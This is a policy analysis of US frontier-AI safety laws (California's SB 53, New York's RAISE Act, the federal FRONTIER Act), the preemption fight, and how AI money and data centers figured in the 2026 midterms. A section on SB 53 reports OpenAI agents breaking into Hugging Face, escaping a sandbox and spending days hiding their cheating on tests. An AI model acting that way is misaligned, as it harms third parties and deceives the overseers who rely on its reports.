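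California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, which is expensive. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

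New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

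Audits are not much use if the auditors are careless or too close to the company. On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane announced the company's support at about the time Governor Gavin Newsom's office said he had signed the bill, according to a Reuters report in the Sowetan. This was too late to have much effect on the outcome, although OpenAI also said that day that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

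Legislators will not see most of what companies report. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and, from 2027, sends the legislature an anonymized summary once a year. The summary could alert a committee to a growing problem, but the committee would have to question companies to learn whose models were involved.

### Did SB 53 require a report of the July breach?

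OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. No one reported any injury from the breach, so neither seems to apply. Another kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, which is far below those thresholds.

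The remaining ground for a report is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to METR, the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking ability rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. But the company could have argued that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required a report.

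This gap in the law made little practical difference for the breach itself, because OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed suspicious activity. The gap matters more for the two earlier incidents, the agents' unexpected communication in May and the internal outage in early July, which OpenAI did not describe publicly until 26 August. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either incident unless the agents were also deceiving the company.

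### What the FRONTIER Act would require

A bill in Congress would close much of this gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the breach. The other sponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

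The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's, except that loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the under secretary for AI security, a new official in the Commerce Department. Agents that escape a sandbox and break into another company's systems seem to clearly qualify. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that a brief escape inside its own systems did not count.

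The duties grow with the size of the developer.

| Type of developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | In the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, pay for a yearly audit and report regularly on risks from internal use |
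| Very large frontier | In the past three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed organization to assess its safety practices, with a report at least every six months |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the yearly audit would check only whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed organizations would have the harder job of judging whether a company's precautions are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to defend a considerable chance of disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

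The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing it wilfully would be a crime. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, so the bill would limit the executive branch too.

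Congress would receive a copy of each order. For ordinary incidents, the under secretary would send it only one anonymized summary a year. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

### Where a federal bill can be stopped

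Many people can stop a federal bill without voting against it. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House science committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

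The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending. The committee's chair can hold up a bill by not scheduling it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. After a committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders usually decide whether the House votes on it, unless 218 members sign a petition to force a vote.

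Bills are even harder to pass in the Senate, where most need 60 votes to end debate. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57 to 43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

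A bill that passes both chambers needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported an AI bill and every member voted, the bill would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. A veto is a real possibility because President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and signed a voluntary accord with its leaders in September.

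The current bill will also expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version, but not the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A Democratic House could still pass the bill, but losing its main Republican author would make it harder to win support from the Senate and the White House.

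### Rival bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Sanders told the Senate in early December that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that experts say people cannot control, according to CityNews. A ban would not depend on companies admitting to incidents afterwards. But the government would have to judge in advance which training runs could produce a superintelligence, and even developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

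Another proposal would require certain AI companies to keep an off switch so that they could stop their systems during a breach. This would complement the FRONTIER Act, since a company can't obey an order to suspend a model unless it is able to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs in October that they do not always control models running on other firms' computers. Crowell & Moring see some bipartisan support emerging for off switches and for a ban on superintelligence.

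Under a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released on 1 October, Congress would decide whether to grant a charter to any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and the company would have to seek approval again every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company". The framework would give Congress something close to the control it has over agencies, because legislators could threaten not to renew a company's charter. Companies would also have a strong reason to spend money on influencing those legislators.

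In September, Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the majority leader, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", but did not say when it would be ready. Thune controls the floor schedule as majority leader, but he and Cruz will be in the minority from January.

### The fight over preemption

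The main dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Companies want one national standard, so preemption is the most valuable thing Congress can offer them in return for binding safety rules. Opponents fear that Congress will grant it and get too little in return.

Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without a federal safety law. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill for fiscal 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

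Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the executive order he signed on 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

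The administration may still have influenced some states. In February the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so Colorado might have changed it anyway. Connecticut, Illinois and California enacted AI laws in 2026 despite the order.

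Congress returned to preemption with the June draft, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, but not how people use them. The draft's effect on existing safety laws was unclear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. But its sponsors explained that it would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Roll Call (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the provision in court to strike down state laws.

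The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. But these are the core of the state safety laws, and the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets in their summary. There could also be a gap before federal rules replaced the state laws. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and the licensed organizations would start work even later. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill in comments carried by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

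Trahan's November version would instead set a floor, overriding state laws that protect people less than the federal law and leaving stronger ones in place. For example, a 72-hour federal reporting deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one. But if a state law covered more companies and imposed smaller fines, a court might have to decide whether it was stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same mixture of rules it has now. If so, companies have less reason to support the bill, and Trump has less reason to sign it.

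### What a recorded vote gives voters

Legislators can support or block a measure without leaving much evidence. In a recorded vote, Congress publishes each member's choice by name, so a voter, journalist or opponent can check it years later. The Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote. In a voice vote, members call out together, and the record shows only which side won. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, meaning nobody objected. The House recorded its vote, 409 to 2, so voters can identify the two members who opposed it.

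Voters have even less to check when a bill never reaches the floor. While the FRONTIER Act waits in committee, every member of the House can claim to favour AI safety rules. Voters can find out who sponsored the bill, but not which of the other members would vote against it. Democrat Sam Liccardo said in September that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor".

Even a recorded vote can be hard to interpret when a bill covers many subjects. In May 2025 the House approved the budget bill that contained the moratorium by 215 votes to 214. The bill also dealt with taxes, health care and much else, so a vote for it was weak evidence of a member's view of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have opposed it if she had. The Senate's vote on 1 July was much more informative because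 it dealt with the moratorium alone.

The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz had led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate, but he voted with its opponents once it was bound to fail. The House's 417 to 3 vote on data center costs has a similar weakness, because members could easily support a bill that only told state regulators to consider new rules.

Voters learn most from a vote on one question where the result is in doubt and the measure would have real effects. A separate vote on the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would come close to meeting those conditions. The new majorities could also pass an AI bill that they expect Trump to veto. The Constitution requires a recorded vote on any attempt to override a veto, so each member who voted would have to do so publicly, even if the override failed.

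### The case for restraint

Industry groups argue that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the association's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it. He warns that smaller businesses could withdraw from states where complying is too difficult.

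The laws on catastrophic risk differ less than those totals suggest. SB 53, Fiefia's failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a company can meet different reporting deadlines by following the shortest. Schruers's example concerns age checks, and most small businesses will never train a model that reaches the threshold. Audits are a better reason for a national standard, because several states could each require their own audit of the same models. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would reduce the differences without weakening the rules.

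The trade group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate provides very little information about what a few large developers would pay to report incidents.

Competition with China is another common argument. Houchin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Houchin wanted a national standard rather than no rules. Reports and audits are unlikely to slow a company much when it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Suspending a leading model for 90 days could delay the company much more.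 The bill allows this only for an imminent catastrophe, but a cautious official might act on weak evidence. The sponsors presumably included a fast hearing and time limits for this reason.

Rules can also protect established companies, which can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors can. OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements, which will not reassure people who worry about this. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by exempting developers from the audits until they have spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million over three years. Jayapal's charters would be riskier for competition because a new company would need the government's permission to operate at all.

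### The case that the laws are too weak

Critics on the other side say the current laws mostly require companies to describe their own precautions. SB 53 makes a large developer publish and follow a framework, but the developer chooses the level of risk at which it will act. British MPs objected to developers having the same freedom in Britain. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the under secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within six months of enactment.

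The fines are small for the largest companies. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could add up, but even $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would equal only about 5% of Anthropic's revenue. Executives would probably worry more about criminal prosecution for wilful defiance.

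Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". An emergency order could easily come too late, especially for a model that had already copied itself or spread to other firms' computers.

Insiders might raise the alarm sooner, but the bill does little to protect them. The June draft included protections for whistleblowers, but the July bill left them out. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. But the sponsors' summary describes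 nothing that would stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since whistleblowing is not one of the three areas the bill would take from the states, but employees elsewhere would have to rely on their own states' laws.

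## Elections: whether voters reward or punish legislators over AI

A member of Congress who lets an AI bill die in committee has little to fear unless voters hold it against them. For that to happen, voters must know what the member did, care enough to change their vote, and have another candidate who would act differently.

On 3 November 2026 Americans, most of whom distrusted AI, elected a new Congress. Democrats who had campaigned against the technology industry won races that their party normally loses. Voters had plenty of other reasons to vote against Republicans that year, so these wins do not by themselves show that voters punished legislators for being soft on AI.

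### What voters need to know and care about

Voters know more about their representatives' records than people often assume. In *Constituents' Responses to Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, Ansolabehere and Jones (2010) asked Americans how they thought their representatives had voted on important bills. Most held beliefs that reflected both the actual vote and the reputation of the representative's party, and they used those beliefs to judge the representative.

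A party's reputation helps voters less on AI, because neither party has a clear one. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both parties had spent millions of dollars on ads attacking data centers. President Trump says that communities refusing data centers will end up "backwards and poor". Yet a super PAC he controls sent a mailer attacking Jamie Ager, a Democratic House candidate in North Carolina, as "open to large AI data centers". (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* found that the mailer's source did not support the claim. Ager had backed a short moratorium. A voter who trusted the mailer would have been wrong about both Ager's position and Trump's.

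AI donors also funded ads that barely mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) describes another, for Chris Gober in Texas, that included the phrase "promoting American technology investment" but did not mention AI directly. Voters who saw these ads could easily have missed that AI policy was the reason for them.

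Even well-informed voters may not act on what they know. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue weighs in a person's vote. Someone can want strict AI rules and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), tracked the same voters through several campaigns and found that they seldom switched candidates to match their policy views, even after a campaign had drawn attention to the issue. More often, they adopted the views of a politician they already supported.

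A single vote in Congress can still hurt legislators at the next election. Nyhan, McGhee, Sides and colleagues found in *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012) that House Democrats who had voted for President Obama's health care reform lost support because of it in the 2010 midterms. Their simulations suggested that the reform may have lost the party its majority. But health care had dominated politics for a year, and a recorded vote had divided House Democrats into supporters and opponents. Congress has held no comparable vote on AI safety.

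### What the exit polls show

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters described AI and data centers as "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Lau and colleagues read the poll as a mandate to address AI policy. But the 56% combines two answers, and it covers data centers as well as AI, so a voter worried about electricity bills counts the same as one worried about human extinction. Voters could also have several major factors and base their choice on only one.

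NBC separately asked voters to pick the most important issue facing the country. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy. AI was not among the six options, so the question doesn't show how it would have ranked. When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last among the answers offered, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The same respondents placed AI companies and data centers among the industries they most wanted Democrats to crack down on.

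The 56% and the 1% are compatible because a voter can say that many issues mattered a lot but only one mattered most. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat who is angry about AI counts toward the 56% but would have voted Democratic anyway. The 1% may miss some voters, since a person who named the cost of living might have been thinking partly of data centers' effect on power prices.

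Republican voters give the clearest sign of low salience. Most of them opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). CBS also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This finding may not independently support NBC's figure, since NBC ran its poll jointly with other news organizations.

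### The Democratic wave

Democrats won new majorities in Congress, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011.

Many of the Republicans who lost would probably have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. A president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and Trump was unpopular. In NBC's poll, 63% of voters disapproved of him, and 44% said they had voted partly to oppose him. Republicans won only 38% of independents, their worst result since at least 1998, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026). CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with most voters saying his tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran was the wrong decision.

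The Ohio Senate race is the best candidate for an exception. Democrat Sherrod Brown built his campaign around opposition to data centers and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Egger reports in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned in a memo before the election that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race. Brown won by about five points, but Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit for *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line". Durkin's polling found that people's worries about data centers were tied to household bills and the cost of living.

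Voters can influence politicians before an election if the politicians expect to lose votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed data centers, but in the summer of 2026 he signed a moratorium on new ones and boasted of halting up to 1,800 projects. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, added new restrictions soon afterwards. Abbott lost to a Democrat who wanted an immediate moratorium, and Shapiro won. The two reversals are better evidence of electoral pressure than either election result, because both governors changed policy while the issue was hurting politicians like them. But the pressure was about buildings and electricity, and neither governor's order dealt with how developers train or test AI models.

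### Two networks with opposite aims

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the election, mostly through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that would override state AI laws. It had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Nearly all of it came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI.

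Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it more of its own money for campaigning. OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize that the networks are independent of them.

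Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress. 41 of them won, and two races were still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won.

Other published totals look very different, mainly because they measure different things. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI and cryptocurrency industry money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a narrower figure from White's tracker.

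| Total | Who spent it | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $117 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Spending on the midterms, partly self-reported | NDTV Profit (the two figures added) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only | Sledge |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs | Primaries and general elections | White |
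| $166 million | Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC | The whole election | NDTV Profit |

Fairshake's $166 million and the AI groups' $79 million total $245 million, close to White's figure. Crypto therefore supplied about two-thirds of the "crypto and AI" money. The gap between $117 million and $79 million is harder to explain. Some of it is spending outside congressional races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race. Public First also passed $3 million to another committee, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. These items explain only a small part of the gap.

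Combining crypto and AI spending also distorts the results. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, at a cost of $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against Brown in Ohio. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. The nine losses also include a Republican in Alabama whom Public First had supported in a primary, so not all were defeats for opponents of regulation.

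These totals exclude Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI and spent more than $445 million, mostly on Republicans. That is several times larger than everyone else's AI money, but Musk has many businesses and political causes, so his donations reveal little about what voters thought of AI.

### The Bores primary in New York

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In November 2025 he was one of many candidates to succeed Representative Jerrold Nadler in Manhattan when Leading the Future made him its first target. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was not close to being the front-runner and that the attack boosted his campaign.

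Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined figure at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation. Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the primary offered little choice on this issue. It is also unclear whether money decided the result, since Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and he had started well behind.

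The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In the general election, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge's sources think it had realized how unpopular AI had become. The network says money has more effect in primaries, when candidates are still becoming known and forming their views on AI.

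### "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Republicans rarely lose, than on any other competitive general election. Senator Lindsey Graham died on 11 July 2026, and his sister Darline Graham was appointed to his seat. She was expected to be a placeholder but ran for a full term with Trump's endorsement. She won the ten-way Republican primary after an August runoff against Representative Ralph Norman, who then refused to campaign with her. Some of Norman's supporters urged conservatives to write in his name instead (Wilson and Adcox, 2026, *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years*).

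Her Democratic opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". A campaign website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), quoted Graham as saying "I just said I'm for data centers" and attacked the AI money supporting her, which it put at over $1.1 million at the time. By election day the total was $4.1 million according to Bloomberg and White, or $4.8 million according to Stan.

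Andrews won by about four points, becoming the first Democrat in 28 years to win a Senate race in South Carolina. Trump had carried the state by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham had won by 10.3 in 2020, according to *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026).

Unlike in the New York primary, the candidates in this race clearly differed on data centers, and Andrews publicized the difference. But local reporters emphasized other reasons for her win. Wilson and Adcox pointed to the Republican feud, health care and petrol prices. Maayan Schechter of South Carolina Public Radio, interviewed for WFAE's *Annie Andrews' surprise Senate win shakes up SC politics* (2026), credited a well-funded campaign about the economy and rural hospitals in "a really good year for Democrats".

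The AI money may have backfired by giving Andrews something to attack, or it may have kept Graham from losing by more, and one result is not enough to tell which. Democrats also took a Senate seat from Republicans in Kansas, where AI groups appear to have spent much less. White counts $81,000 in support of the Republican, and Truthdig reports that a group linked to Leading the Future ordered at least $1.1 million of ads there. An upset that year therefore probably did not require AI money on the scale of South Carolina's.

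### Why win rates do not measure influence

Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but these rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose to support. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Donors can get a nearly perfect win rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway, which White calls the "back the winners" strategy. White found this strategy in the crypto industry in 2024, when 82% of the candidates endorsed by one advocacy group already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

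The wave also distorts the comparison, because the Republican candidates' party explains their defeats in the closest races better than their views on AI do. Most Republicans backed by either network lost those races, whether their backers wanted more regulation or less. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but some of the losers were Republicans his own network had supported.

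Winning candidates don't always do what their donors hope. After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, he supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. But donors may be paying for access, which would help them when legislators negotiate the details of a bill.

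Money can also work as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that the super PAC Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of working on AI safety at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If the threat works, a legislator decides not to sponsor a bill, and the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything. A company's backers can make such a threat, but a federal agency can't, because it isn't allowed to spend money on elections. The threat doesn't have to frighten many legislators, because 41 senators can block a bill, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted after the election.

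The 2026 results probably weakened the threat. Fairshake had helped to defeat Brown in 2024, and other industries copied its methods. Two years later it spent $64 million against him and lost. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. That may be truer in general elections than in primaries, where fewer people vote and a few million dollars can make an unknown challenger well known. In a Republican primary in Montana, for example, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points to an opponent who received $877,000 in help from Leading the Future's side. Olszewski blamed the money, but with a margin that wide his opponent might have won without it.

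A better test of whether voters punish legislators over AI would compare incumbents of the same party, in similar districts, who had voted differently on an AI bill. If those who opposed safety rules lost more support between 2024 and 2026, AI would be a plausible cause. Nyhan and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for health care because House Democrats had split on a recorded vote. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws doesn't allow one, because almost every senator voted the same way.

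Testing whether the threat deters legislators would require evidence from before the election. Researchers could check whether legislators facing a difficult primary became less likely to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future targeted Bores, compared with colleagues who had no serious challenger. They would also need to examine the bills' contents, because a frightened legislator might still sponsor a weak bill.

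### Voting on data centers directly

In some towns and counties, voters did not have to rely on a legislator. On 3 November 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in ten states, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for industrial projects. (Some counts put the number of measures slightly higher.)

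Voters can decide a ballot measure without also choosing a party, which removes most of the difficulties of judging a legislator. The results were therefore clearer than any in the races for Congress. According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), 77% of voters rejected data center development, although an opposition group estimated that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that approved restrictions.

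These places were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives, so the votes tended to happen where opponents had already organized. But national polls also show opposition to AI data centers. In a March Gallup poll, over 70% of Americans opposed building them in their local area.

Some of the successful measures restrict only certain data centers, although Capital B describes them as bans or halts on all planned facilities. Some of Ohio's 21 measures were outright bans, but those in towns such as Defiance and Sunbury apply only to data centers using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Voters in a Wisconsin community gave themselves a veto over any development costing more than $450 million. Some votes elsewhere were only advisory. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, imposes a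 ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

The 25-megawatt limits would still exclude the largest AI projects. Meta is building a data center in New Albany, Ohio, designed to reach 1 gigawatt, 40 times the limit. But National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects projects that already have approval. A developer that cannot build in one town can also try another. The restrictions may help companies that already own data centers by making it harder for new competitors to build. If enough places adopted the restrictions, they could slow the training of large models, as the federal data center bills might.

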